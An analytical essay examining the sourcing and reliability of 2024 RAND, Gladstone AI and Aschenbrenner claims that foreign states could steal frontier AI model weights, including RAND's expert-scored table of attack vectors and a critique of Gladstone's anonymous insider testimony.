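# The evidence behind the 2024 reports on state theft of AI model weights

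## The reports, who wrote them and what they claimed

In 2024 several authors in the United States warned that foreign governments could steal the most capable AI models from the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (the "frontier labs"). RAND, a nonprofit research organisation based in California, published a long technical study of the problem. Gladstone AI, a four-person consultancy, raised it in an action plan for the US State Department. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote a chapter about it in a series of essays. Much of the discussion was about the models' weights.

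### Why a thief would want the weights

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed scheme for combining them, called the architecture. Engineers choose the architecture before training, and the model learns the weights from massive datasets during training. RAND's newsletter *Policy Currents* (2024) described the weights as the variables that "encode the core intelligence of an AI". Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of security, said in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that an attacker with the whole file has "the entire neural network".

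The argument for treating weights as the main prize is that stealing them spares a thief the cost of training. A thief who had only a model's design would still need to gather the training data, pay for the computing time and repeat the training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the final version of RAND's study, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who had the weights would need only the architecture, which the thief might be able to infer from the structure of the weights, and the computing power to run the model, which the study estimates at less than $0.005 per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The developer would also be unable to monitor or restrict use of the stolen copy.

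Nevo and colleagues also concentrated on weights because they are easier to defend than architectures. Many employees need to know a model's architecture, and one engineer can memorise it. Weights take up terabytes, and most people who work with a model never need to read the whole file, so a company has a fair chance of guarding them. RAND covered the know-how that goes into building models in a July 2026 study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. This know-how sits in source code, documents and people's heads, and someone can give it away in a short conversation. A state that wants to use a leading model at once gains most from the weights, but one that wants to build its own next model might well prefer the know-how. Claims about "theft from AI labs" often leave unclear which of the two the speaker means.

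### RAND's two reports

RAND published an interim report in 2023 by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav, Ajay Karpur, Jeff Alstott and Jason Matheny, whom the Hoover Institution identifies as RAND's president and chief executive. A White House executive order that autumn had already required developers of powerful models to tell the government who held the weights and how they protected them.

The final report followed in May 2024. Yogev Bar-On and Henry Alexander Bradley had joined the list of authors and Matheny had left it, though the authors thank him, among others, for editing, reviewing and strategic thinking. The funding note in RAND (2024) says that gifts from RAND's supporters paid for the work but does not name the donors, so a reader cannot tell from it whether any of them had a stake in the conclusions. The two peer reviewers were Josh Wallin of the Center for New American Security, a Washington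 think tank, and Michael Vermeer, who works at RAND.

One author, Lahav, had a commercial interest, having come from Pattern Labs, a security company that now trades as Irregular. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a page on the company's site, presents the study as the joint work of RAND and Irregular's chief executive. Among other steps, the study recommends that labs hire advanced outside teams to test their systems by attacking them, which is work for security companies. Nothing suggests that this interest shaped the findings, and the study would have been poor without people from the security industry. Nevo's interest is political. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay he wrote later, argues for a push to protect American AI against the strongest state attackers and takes the terms of the 2024 study as its starting point.

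The labs contributed willingly to the study. RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and Clinton is among those it thanks by name.

Most of the study consists of scales and lists. Nevo and colleagues list 38 attack vectors, distinct ways of getting closer to the weights, from bribing an employee to exploiting a zero-day (a software flaw that its maker does not know of or has not yet fixed). They sort attackers into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. They also define five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand attackers of the corresponding grade, and give each level a benchmark listing the minimum measures a system would need.

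| Grade | The attacking operation (OC) | What a system at that security level (SL) can do | Examples from the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise; several days; up to $1,000; no existing infrastructure or access | Likely thwart amateur attempts | Multifactor authentication, a log of who had access |
| 2 | One broadly capable professional; several weeks; up to $10,000; personal hacking infrastructure | Likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts | Weights on servers only, never on local devices |
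| 3 | Ten experienced professionals; several months; up to $1 million; major infrastructure. Also insiders, who have less money and skill but real access | Likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insiders | An insider threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | 100 people from several professions; a year; up to $10 million; state resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
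| 5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge; several years; up to $1 billion; access that a state has built up over decades | "Could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production use, eight independent layers |

The grades are points on a continuous scale, and each includes the abilities of those below it. State operations fill the top two grades. RAND estimates that the leading cyber nations can each run an OC4 operation more than a hundred times a year, while OC5 covers the handful of operations that the most capable states care about most. "A state could steal the weights" may therefore mean that a lab faces a fairly routine intelligence operation, or that it would lose to an effort of a thousand people and a billion dollars, and the two call for different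 defences. RAND says that systems at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop their attackers, but for SL5 it says only that someone could plausibly claim this.

They write that nobody can at present protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, and that SL5, the top grade, is out of reach. They think the missing measures might take about five years to develop and deploy. The limit is the state of the art in defence, so it would apply even to a very well-run company.

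*Securing AI Model Weights* offers little evidence of how well the labs were actually doing, and was not meant to. It grades no company, named or unnamed, against its five security levels, and it calls working out which real systems meet which level challenging and even controversial. Its estimates of how likely an attack is to succeed assume a victim with the defences of an average technology firm, equivalent to SL1. It comes closest to a verdict in its summary, which lists eight urgent measures, such as reducing the number of people who can reach the weights, and says that frontier labs had not yet fully implemented them. Elsewhere it reports that many of its experts thought many organisations, including AI developers, already had many of the measures in place, especially at the lower levels.

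### Gladstone's action plan

*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) covers what the US government should do about catastrophic risks from AI, which it divides into weaponisation and loss of control. It proposes export controls, a new regulatory agency with licensing powers and eventually an international regime. The lead author was Edouard Harris, Gladstone's chief technology officer. His co-authors were his brother Jeremie, the chief executive, and Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official who had run the firm before Jeremie.

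The State Department paid for Gladstone's report. Billy Perrigo, in TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, used public records to trace the commission to a $250,000 federal contract dating from November 2022. Gladstone delivered the 247-page report on 26 February 2024, and it became public on 11 March. A notice on the first page says that the views are the authors' own and do not reflect those of the State Department or the US government, but much of the later coverage did not mention it.

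Gladstone earns its living from the government it was advising, by running technical briefings on AI for government employees. The brothers had been briefing officials since 2021, and after such briefings a State Department bureau concerned with weapons proliferation put out the tender that Gladstone won. In GZERO's interview *Avoiding extinction*, Jeremie Harris said they had concluded early that AI was about to accelerate, had briefed everyone from cabinet secretaries down, and had at last found a team that saw the point. So the firm had helped to persuade its client that the risk deserved a report. Parts of the plan recommend that the government spend heavily on educating officials about AI, which is what Gladstone sells.

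Beall's interest was openly political. He left the firm to start Americans for AI Safety, a super PAC (a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), and launched it on the day the plan came out, aiming to get AI safety legislation passed by the end of 2024. The Harris brothers' proposals, however, would have restricted the industry they came from. They had founded an AI company and had friends at the frontier labs, and they told TIME they expected many in the industry to find the proposals overzealous.

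The executive summary names no peer reviewers. Jeremie Harris told GZERO that the firm had held workshops where officials and weapons experts from across the US government challenged its analysis and recommendations. These workshops tested the work to some extent, but outsiders cannot see what the participants objected to or what the firm changed in response. Harris and colleagues warned that some of their recommendations might be flawed and that subject experts should vet them.

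The plan's summary covers theft in one sentence. The authors write that the prospect of inadequate security at the labs raises the risk that someone could steal the most advanced AI systems and turn them against American interests. They do not mention weights there or say who the thief might be. The only source they cite for the sentence is an earlier deliverable from 2023 by the same three authors.

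### Aschenbrenner's chapter

Leopold Aschenbrenner self-published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, and no organization commissioned it. In the chapter on security, he argued that the labs were leaving their most important secrets, both know-how and model weights, within easy reach of the Chinese state. He had worked at one of the labs. He had also founded an investment firm focused on advanced AI, so he had a financial interest in the technology whose importance he was describing. The chapter is an essay, and its claims about lab security are the testimony of one informed and financially interested person.

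### Three claims

The warnings tend to combine three claims: that states are able to steal weights, that the labs are easy to break into, and that theft has already happened. Each can be true or false separately, so evidence for one is at best weak evidence for another. A state that spent enough might be able to steal from a lab with excellent defences. A lab with poor defences might have lost nothing because nobody capable had yet tried. A single recruited employee could also have taken a model from a company with mostly good security.

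RAND and Gladstone differ considerably in which of the three claims they made, and Gladstone went further in conversation than in its report. Their words on each claim appear side by side below, with a dash where a document doesn't address the claim.

| Document | Capability | Porousness | Occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevo and colleagues, May 2024 | Protecting internet-connected models "against the most capable threat actors is currently not feasible" | Urgent measures are "not yet comprehensively implemented in frontier AI organizations" | On theft by a state: –. On leaks: "at least one known case (and arguably two)" |
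| Harris and colleagues, executive summary, February 2024 | AI systems "could be stolen from their U.S. developers" | "The prospect of inadequate security at frontier AI labs" | – |
| The Harris brothers in The Washington Times, June 2024 | – | Practices that "security professionals would be really concerned about if they saw them" | Work done in the United States "is just being stolen on a routine basis" |

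The leaks in RAND's column on occurrence involved models from Meta and the French company Mistral that ended up in public circulation. Nevo and colleagues do not attribute either leak to a government, and they make no claim about whether states have stolen model weights. They do say with confidence that the best-resourced attackers could steal them.

Gladstone made its strongest statements three months after the plan appeared. It told The Washington Times (2024) that it had recently met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other labs, and it described staff working on their laptops in a nearby Starbucks and others running experiments on AI models without proper supervision. It declined to tie any of the problems to a particular lab, to protect its sources. Google DeepMind replied that it took security seriously, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond. The State Department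 called Gladstone's work "just one of many sources" that it might consult.

In this June interview, Edouard Harris described theft as routine, whereas in February the firm had written of systems that "could be stolen". The newspaper printed no incident, date or source to support his claim. He referred to "the stuff that we are developing", which might cover weights, source code, research ideas or all of them. His statement would be true even if Chinese intelligence had been taking research ideas for years and had never taken any weights. He was arguing against people who resist safety measures for fear that China will catch up.

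The claim that lab security is porous rests mostly on what lab staff told interviewers on condition of anonymity. The claim that states are able to steal weights rests on the judgement of security experts, past operations against other targets, and cases that people with government experience say they know of but cannot publish. Any thefts that have occurred should appear in the record of incidents, to the extent that companies and prosecutors have made it public. Later documents cite the earlier ones, so a claim can gain authority without anyone rechecking the evidence.

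## Anonymous interviews with lab staff

Gladstone's account of weak security at the frontier labs rests largely on what lab staff told it in private. It has not named these people or said which lab each works for, so readers have to trust Gladstone on what its contacts said and how much they could have known.

### What Gladstone published about its method

Harris and colleagues describe their method in one sentence of the executive summary. They spoke with more than two hundred people over thirteen months. These were officials in the American, British and Canadian governments, staff of the major cloud providers and AI safety organisations, security and computing experts, and "formal and informal contacts" at the labs. They do not say there how many of the two hundred worked at a lab, how they found them, what they asked, or what made a contact informal.

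TIME names OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta among the interviewees' employers, and VentureBeat mentions executives as well as researchers. VentureBeat also dates the start of the work to October 2022, sixteen months before Gladstone delivered the plan, so the thirteen months presumably cover only part of the project. The best clue to the questions is GZERO's report that Gladstone asked people "what risks keep them up at night", though that may be only the journalist's paraphrase. If Gladstone did put it that way, it was asking for worries, and someone who thought their employer's defences were decent would have had little to contribute. RAND, by contrast, counted the lab staff among its experts and published its interview protocol.

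Gladstone's contacts were probably not typical lab employees. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) quotes Jeremie Harris as saying that the firm had become "a de-facto clearing house for the concerns of frontier researchers" who doubted that their organisations would avoid catastrophe. People with such doubts had a reason to talk to Gladstone that most of their contented colleagues lacked. Harris also said that those who follow the risks most closely, and often know the most, tend to be the most worried. That may be true, but he formed this impression by talking to worried people.

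The selection of interviewees matters most for claims about how common an opinion is. Suppose the labs employed two thousand technical staff in total and only one in fifty thought security was poor. A firm that had heard from half of those forty people could truthfully write that "many" staff were worried, and it could write the same if nine in ten were. Selection matters much less for a report of a particular fact. If one engineer had seen model weights on an unprotected server, it would hardly matter how many colleagues shared her general view of the company.

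### A judgement that changed owners

Perrigo printed two sentences about theft from the full plan. In one, Gladstone reports that security at many frontier labs could not, "by the private judgment of many of their own technical staff", withstand a sustained campaign by "a sophisticated attacker" to extract the labs' intellectual property. In the other, Gladstone gives its own view that, without direct help from the US government, attempts to steal models would probably succeed, "if they have not already".

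Gladstone had written nearly the same thing in November 2023, less than four months earlier, without mentioning staff. In *Survey of AI Technologies and AI R&D Trajectories*, which they later cited for the warning about theft in the plan's summary, Harris, Harris and Beall (2023) wrote "we assess that" many labs could not withstand such a campaign by "a nation-state attacker". The February version uses almost identical wording but attributes the judgement to the labs' own technical staff.

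Gladstone may have based the 2023 assessment on conversations with lab staff all along and said so only in 2024. Or it may have put its assessment to staff over the winter and found that many agreed, in which case they were endorsing a view Gladstone already held. A less innocent possibility is that Gladstone attributed its own opinion to better-placed people. There is a small hint against the first explanation in the survey. Elsewhere in it, Gladstone credits conversations with researchers when it has them, for instance on large companies' worries about public opinion or on hedge funds offering lab staff salaries in the millions. On security it wrote only "we assess". This evidence is thin, but it is enough to stop a reader from counting the survey and the plan as two separate findings.

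The citation in the plan's summary does not settle the matter, because it refers to the survey's section on notable companies and their products. That section describes the models that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and their rivals had built, but not how the labs guard them. The survey discusses theft about twenty pages later, using the example of Meta's LLaMA model, which leaked in March 2023 after Meta had released it to selected academic researchers. In the same passage, Harris and colleagues say in the labs' favour that employees often have to use a model through an interface that accepts inputs and returns outputs, so that they cannot copy the weights.

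The description of the attacker also changed between the two versions, from "nation-state" to "sophisticated". According to RAND, nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable states. If the staff had those states in mind, their judgement would have been true even of a very well defended lab, so it is very weak evidence that the labs were easy to break into. If they were thinking of a well-organised criminal group, the same judgement describes a serious failing. "Sophisticated attacker" covers both, and the labs would need to respond quite differently in each case.

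### From general complaints to anecdotes

Staff also raised broader safety concerns that were not about theft. One person told Gladstone that their lab had a lax approach to safety because it did not want to slow down, and another said that their lab could not contain a human-level AI if it built one.

In the press release for its June 2024 policy guide for Congress, Gladstone AI (2024) quoted Edouard Harris as saying that reports from lab insiders had shown safety and security practices to be "critically inadequate", but gave no example. Jeremie Harris said that the firm had been the first to collect reports from "whistleblowers" at the labs. In March he had told Perrigo that many of these people were considering going public, but feared that they would lose their influence over important decisions if they did. So it seems that many of the whistleblowers cited in June had raised their concerns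 privately with a consultancy, which could pass them on but had no power to inspect the labs' records to verify them.

The concrete stories came three days after the press release, in an interview with The Washington Times (2024). Gladstone had met those insiders only recently, so it may have heard some of the stories after it finished the plan, and they may not come from the two hundred conversations.

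The table below lists the statements about lab security that Gladstone attributed to insiders or based on its inquiries. The second column counts the people or organisations that relayed each statement from the person with direct knowledge to the reader.

| Statement | Hands | Could an outsider check it? | Is it about weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many technical staff judge security inadequate against a sophisticated attacker (plan, quoted by Perrigo) | Two: Gladstone and the journalist | No. No lab, number or job title | It concerns intellectual property in general |
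| Attempts to steal models would probably succeed, "if they have not already" (same) | None. This is the authors' inference | No | Yes, it concerns models |
| Practices are "critically inadequate" (Gladstone AI) | One: Gladstone, which summarised what insiders said | No | Not stated |
| Staff work on their laptops in a nearby Starbucks (The Washington Times) | One if Jeremie Harris saw it himself, otherwise two or more | Perhaps, if he had named the lab | No |
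| Individuals run experiments on laptops without proper supervision (same) | Probably two or more, since Gladstone "learned of" it | Only with access to the lab | Models, but the fear is loss of control |
| A security official saw no sign of Chinese theft (same) | Three or four | No | Models that resemble the lab's own |
| Security is "far lower" at smaller labs (same) | Unknown | No | Not stated |
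| American work "is just being stolen on a routine basis" (same) | Unknown | No. The newspaper printed no case | "The stuff that we are developing" |

The Starbucks remark in the table reveals little about the weights. Jeremie Harris did not say what was on the laptops or what they could connect to. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, far more than most people would keep on a laptop, and Gladstone reported in its own survey that labs often stop employees from accessing them directly. A thief who stole a laptop or captured its user's login details might still get at source code or internal messages and could try to reach the weights from there. Success would depend on what the lab checks before it grants access, which Harris did not describe. As the newspaper pointed out, working from a café is ordinary in the American technology industry.

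The unsupervised experiments could matter more, because someone running a model outside a controlled environment might have a copy of it. However, the newspaper presented them as a reason to fear that experimenters might lose control of an AI. It did not say whether the models were the labs' best, small test versions or models that anyone can download. If anyone could download them, the story has no bearing on theft.

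### The security official who saw no Chinese copies

One story in The Washington Times does concern the theft of models. A security official at an unnamed lab told an AI worker there that the lab was not concerned about Chinese theft, because no model resembling the lab's work had emerged in China. "One insider" relayed the conversation to Edouard Harris, who told the newspaper. The official's remark passed through three people before it reached readers (the worker, Harris and the reporter), or four if the insider was not the worker. Harris does not seem to have spoken to the official.

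The remark also expanded as it was retold. Jeremie Harris restated it in the first person, as if the official were speaking, and added that no Chinese model had matched the lab's results on public leaderboards, which rank models by test scores. A reader could easily take this for a quotation. The newspaper then described the Gladstone team as perplexed that "leading labs" expected Chinese thieves to flaunt what they had stolen, although the story concerns one official at one lab.

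If the official did say this, the reasoning was poor, because a state that had stolen a model would have good reasons to keep it off public leaderboards. The remark would be worrying from the person responsible for preventing theft. But security staff often give colleagues short answers, and they can't share some of what they know about attempted break-ins with researchers, so the official may have had other grounds that the worker never heard. Asking the official could have resolved this, but Gladstone's promise to protect its sources probably made that impossible.

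The official took the lack of evidence as a sign that no theft had happened. In the same article, Edouard Harris claimed that theft was routine. No published evidence supported his claim either, though he may have been relying on something he could not share.

### Weighing witnesses without names

Intelligence Community Directive 206 sets sourcing requirements for the analysis that American intelligence agencies circulate. Analysts must cite their sources and describe what bears on each source's quality. Together with a companion directive on analytic standards, it has them consider each source's access to the information, motives, biases and expertise, and whether anyone has validated the reporting. It also provides for a summary of the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole. The directive did not bind Gladstone, a contractor to a policy bureau, but it is a useful standard for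 comparison because it was written for people who cannot name their sources. For example, an analyst can describe a source as an engineer who administers access to a lab's servers without identifying the engineer.

At least once, in a passage of the plan that Perrigo reports, Gladstone cites an expert with "direct knowledge" of one lab's practices, who judged that the lab was gaming its safety tests. It attributes its security claims only to "technical staff", which could mean the people who run the lab's network or people who train models and have never seen its access logs. A researcher knows whether colleagues take laptops to cafés and how many approvals it takes to open a file, but probably not whether the company monitors its network well enough to spot an intruder. The only lab security official in any of these stories was not worried, and that account is second-hand at best.

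Several people who tell the same story count as separate witnesses only if they learned it independently. Research staff at the leading labs are a small, connected group, and Harris and colleagues note in their survey that people leave one lab to join or found another. One complaint could therefore spread between companies and reach Gladstone several times. The Harris brothers' friends at the labs probably knew one another as well. The phrase "many frontier AI labs" is also strange, since the plan names three examples. Readers would want to know if all the testimony came from two of them.

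The staff were criticising their own employers, with something to lose and no obvious reward, which gives their accounts some credibility. Some may also have wanted the government to slow the labs down because they feared losing control of AI, and officials in Washington readily listen to warnings about Chinese theft. That possible motive does not make their accounts false, but it is a reason to ask them for specifics.

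Gladstone's motives also matter because it chose what to repeat. Gladstone AI says it avoids money from investors and donors, which protects it from pressure by the AI industry but leaves it dependent on its government customers. Edouard Harris said that he and his brother were at first somewhat sceptical about regulating frontier AI, and that insiders changed their minds. Testimony is more persuasive when it convinces a sceptic, but the brothers were already briefing officials on the risks of AI by then, so they can only have been sceptical about regulation, not about the danger.

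The accounts' main weakness is that none identifies a lab, a date or a system, so nobody can look for a second source. The number of published reports is misleading, because TIME, The Washington Times and Gladstone's own press release all relied on Gladstone for what staff said about security. Perrigo quoted excerpts that Gladstone had chosen, without naming the speakers or their companies. A second source would have to be someone who knew the labs' defences and had not gone through Gladstone, or an event that exposed those defences, such as a break-in.

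### The case for anonymity, and the replies

People at the labs had good reasons to stay anonymous. Jeremie Harris told Perrigo that someone who goes public is unlikely to have a say in the company's next important decision. More obviously, staff risked being fired. They also faced legal pressure. A few weeks before Gladstone published its guide, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to disparage the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then said that it would not take the equity away and released former employees from the agreements, but staff who spoke to Gladstone in 2023 could not have known that it would.

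Anonymity also explains some of the vagueness. Naming the lab in a story about a conversation between a security official and an AI worker would identify both of them to their colleagues, which is a fair reason to leave the name out. It doesn't explain why Gladstone left out totals, which would have been more informative than the anecdotes in the newspaper. Without exposing anyone, the firm could have written, for example, that it spoke to thirty lab employees at four companies, that five of them worked in security and that two had personally seen a serious flaw.

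Gladstone also refused to name the labs, so no company could deny the story about the security official, because none knew whether it was about them. None of the four companies TIME contacted in March responded immediately. Google DeepMind's statement to The Washington Times in June discussed developing AI responsibly and sharing research practices. It did not mention laptops or access to models, so it neither confirmed nor rebutted Gladstone's account. The other companies' silence is also weak evidence, since companies rarely gain by discussing their defences in a newspaper.

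The Washington Times also reported that Google DeepMind told members of the House of Representatives in 2023 that it was rethinking how it published research because of concerns about China. A source close to those lawmakers thought the company's researchers seemed more concerned with research security than academics were. This source is also unnamed, and academics publish most of what they do, so being more concerned than they are does not require much concern. Still, this is a small piece of contrary testimony that did not come through Gladstone.

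The State Department did not answer TIME's requests for comment in March. In June it told The Washington Times that people in the AI community held "differing views" on the nature and urgency of the risk. Officials had the full plan and could have asked Gladstone about its sources, but they did not say in their statement whether they had, or whether they believed the claims about security.

Outside experts said even less about the labs' defences. Commenting on Gladstone's recommendations, Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government was extremely unlikely to ban large training runs, and questioned whether an American ban on releasing model weights openly would work. Steve Bunnell, a former adviser at the Department of Homeland Security, praised Gladstone in the firm's own press release for preparing the department's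 leaders for generative AI. This praise from a client shows that officials valued the briefings, but it has no bearing on whether the interviews were representative.

### A named insider and a later report

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave similar warnings under his own name in June 2024, which makes him easier to assess. He was a researcher at OpenAI until the company dismissed him that April. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he had written an internal memo describing OpenAI's security as badly insufficient to stop foreign actors from stealing weights or key research secrets, and had later shared it with board members. He said the company had told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI denied that it dismissed him over his security concerns and disputed his description of its security.

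Readers can check Aschenbrenner's account in most of the ways that Gladstone's anonymous interviews don't allow. His employer, job and dates are known, the company knew what he was alleging and could answer, and a court or congressional committee could ask to see his memo. Readers can also see his motives, which include a quarrel with the company and a financial interest in advanced AI. But he can establish less than his essay suggests, because he was a researcher rather than a member of the security team and had seen only one lab from the inside. For the other labs, he relied on what he had heard.

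His testimony confirms that at least one technical employee at a leading lab held the opinion Gladstone attributed to many. But he may not be the independent second source that Gladstone's account lacks. Gladstone's sources are secret, so nobody outside can tell whether he or his close colleagues were among them. If they were, the two accounts partly report the same views.

In April 2025 Gladstone published *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report by the two Harris brothers on how the United States might protect a national effort to build AI far more capable than humans. Its sourcing was somewhat better than that of the 2024 material, which had cited "technical staff" at unnamed labs. The brothers now cited a former OpenAI researcher, who said that staff had reported security flaws at the company internally and that the flaws had then gone unfixed for months. Readers could roughly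 judge what access such a person had, and OpenAI was able to respond, telling TIME that the claims appeared to be outdated. The researcher was still anonymous, and it remained unclear when the flaws existed and whether anyone had used them, but OpenAI's own records could settle the dispute.

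## RAND's expert estimates of what attackers can do

Like Gladstone, RAND talked to people inside the labs for its 2024 study. Gladstone mostly passed on what staff thought of their employers' defences, whereas Nevo and colleagues asked about attackers. They turned the answers into 190 scores, one for each of 38 attack vectors at each of five levels of operational capacity. No other evidence in the 2024 reports comes as close to measuring whether states can steal weights.

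### The people and the questions

Of the 32 interviewees, eight were senior security staff at frontier AI companies, six held other senior posts there, and four were independent AI experts who had once worked at frontier labs. More than half of the interviewees had therefore worked at a frontier lab. Another six were national security officials who specialised in information security, six were prominent figures in the security industry, and two specialised in insider threats. RAND does not describe ten of the interviewees (the other senior staff and the independent AI experts) as security specialists. Only the six officials had jobs in which they would routinely learn what foreign intelligence services do, though some of the others may have held such jobs earlier.

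Nevo and colleagues thanked 18 of their experts by name, including Chris Inglis, a former US national cyber director, and Anne Neuberger, then a senior White House adviser on cybersecurity. Readers can look up the qualifications of these 18 people, but not those of Gladstone's contacts. They cannot connect any of the 18 with a particular estimate. Nevo and colleagues also warn that the experts did not all support every conclusion.

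The team published the questions from its first interviews and called the protocol informal. Interviewers varied the wording and left out questions that did not suit the expert. They asked which threats the labs should address, which threats people underrated, and which defences deserved priority given their costs. They also asked whom else they should talk to and whether the expert would read drafts. The published list has no question about probabilities and none about how well lab staff think their own company guards its weights, though one question covers threats that AI companies had not sufficiently secured against. The study therefore did not systematically question the 14 lab staff it interviewed about the state of lab security, which they were well placed to describe.

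These interviews suited their purpose of collecting ideas for a list, but they are a poor way to sample opinion. Experts asked for further names tend to suggest people they already know and respect. The team also asked which threats were underrated but not which were overrated, which encourages people to add to the list. It did ask for views on the more controversial items it had already heard, which gave sceptics a chance to disagree.

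### From opinions to scores

The scores came from later conversations, in which the team first asked experts to rate the feasibility of attack vectors on a five-point scale. It then showed them its tentative scores and asked for corrections, and finally held workshops where they could argue in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and the team encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong.

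This was a sensible use of the experts' time, but it makes a missing comment hard to interpret. An expert who did not comment on a score may have agreed with it, had no opinion or run out of time. Nevo and colleagues do not report how many experts supported each score. If a typical expert commented on ten of the 38 vectors, the average vector would have received about eight comments, and the less controversial ones probably fewer.

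Showing people a provisional figure also tends to pull their own estimates towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In the 1950s, RAND researchers began to develop the Delphi method to address a related problem, that dominant personalities can steer a panel. Panel members answer separately and anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. The 2024 team also revised in rounds, but it ended by putting its experts in a room together, where a senior or confident person can sway the rest.

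The published scores are a "rough (rounded) average". Some experts offered ranges or general remarks instead of numbers, so RAND describes the result as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, not a mathematical average. RAND had to decide how much a remark such as "rare, but the best services can do it" should count relative to a score of 3. Those judgments may have been sound, but nobody else could repeat them from what RAND published.

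They also disregarded scores that existing evidence directly contradicted, such as a claim that a vector is infeasible for some category of attacker when several attackers in that category have already used it. Because a successful attack proves that the attack is possible and almost nothing could prove that it is impossible, this rule will have removed low scores far more often than high ones. It is also stricter than the scale requires. The lowest score allows for a chance of success of up to 20%, so it could still be correct for attackers who are known to have succeeded three times if they also failed in thirty attempts that nobody recorded.

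### What a score measures

A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80% and 5 means more than 80%. The table below lists 12 of the 38 vectors, with some of Nevo and colleagues' labels reworded more plainly.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting software that the victim has not updated | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
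| Social engineering (tricking staff into helping) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Tampering with code that the victim builds into its own software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding extra, less secure copies of sensitive data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing staff or winning their cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Direct access to zero-days at scale | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
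| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Side-channel attacks (reading signals that equipment gives off) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Model extraction (working out the weights from the model's outputs) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The experts gave states (OC4 and OC5) high scores. Twenty of the 38 vectors have a 5 in the OC5 column, and 18 have at least a 4 in the OC4 column. But 13 also have at least a 4 in the OC3 column, which covers criminal syndicates and insiders. According to these experts, then, a capable criminal group could also succeed against a victim of this kind.

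The assumed victim, an average technology firm at SL1, explains much of this. Nevo and colleagues describe SL1 as insufficient against all but the most trivial attackers. They made one exception, which was that if a vector consists of defeating a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the experts were to assume the company had that defence. The victim's weak security was therefore an assumption of the exercise, not a finding about AI companies. A lab with SL2 or SL3 defences should do better, but the report has no table of scores against such a lab, so a reader cannot tell by how much.

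RAND counts an attack as successful if it directly contributes to the attacker's ability to steal the weights, even if the attacker still needs other attacks to get them. Breaking into a random company device with no useful permissions doesn't count, but using the same flaw to move closer to the weights does. So the 5 for social engineering in the OC5 column means that a top state would very probably get a useful foothold in an average company by tricking its staff, a claim most security professionals would have agreed with before GPT-4.

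The scores also combine ability with willingness. Nevo and colleagues asked for the chance that the weakness exists, that the attacker can exploit it, and that the attacker would accept the cost and risk of doing so if stealing the weights required it. A low score could therefore mean that a state is unable to carry out an attack or that it is unwilling to. A company planning its defence probably wants to know this combined chance, but the combined chance is less suitable as evidence that states are able to steal weights, because that claim concerns ability alone.

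The scores in the bottom rows of the table are hard to take literally. The 2 for military takeover would mean at least a one in five chance that a state making a top-priority effort would be willing and able to seize the company by force. The 4 for an armed break-in would mean a chance of 60% or more. Perhaps the experts had in mind companies in places a hostile army might reach. More likely, some of them used the scale as a ranking, in which 2 meant "more plausible than 1", and paid little attention to the percentages. If so, arithmetic with the scores would be unreliable.

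### Inconsistencies in the 2024 study

The study defines the attacker in two ways. The box that explains the scores defines each score as representing the most capable actor in its category, while the note under the table says it represents "a single arbitrary actor" from the category, attacking a single arbitrary target. The categories are broad, so the difference can be large. Suppose the best agency in OC4 had a 70% chance of getting an agent hired and a typical one had 30%. The correct score would be 4 under the box's definition and 2 under the note's. Nevo and colleagues say they gave the box's definitions to the experts during discussions, so the box's definition is probably the right one. If so, the scores are closer to an upper limit for each category than to an average.

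Some of the totals do not agree either. The number of interviewees is 32 in the methods chapter but 31 in the conclusion. The summary gives "about a dozen" vectors that are likely infeasible for nonstate actors but feasible for states, while two later chapters give eight. In the published scores, nine vectors have a 1 in each of the first three columns and a higher score in at least one of the last two. The extra vector is most likely military takeover, which scores above 1 only at OC5.

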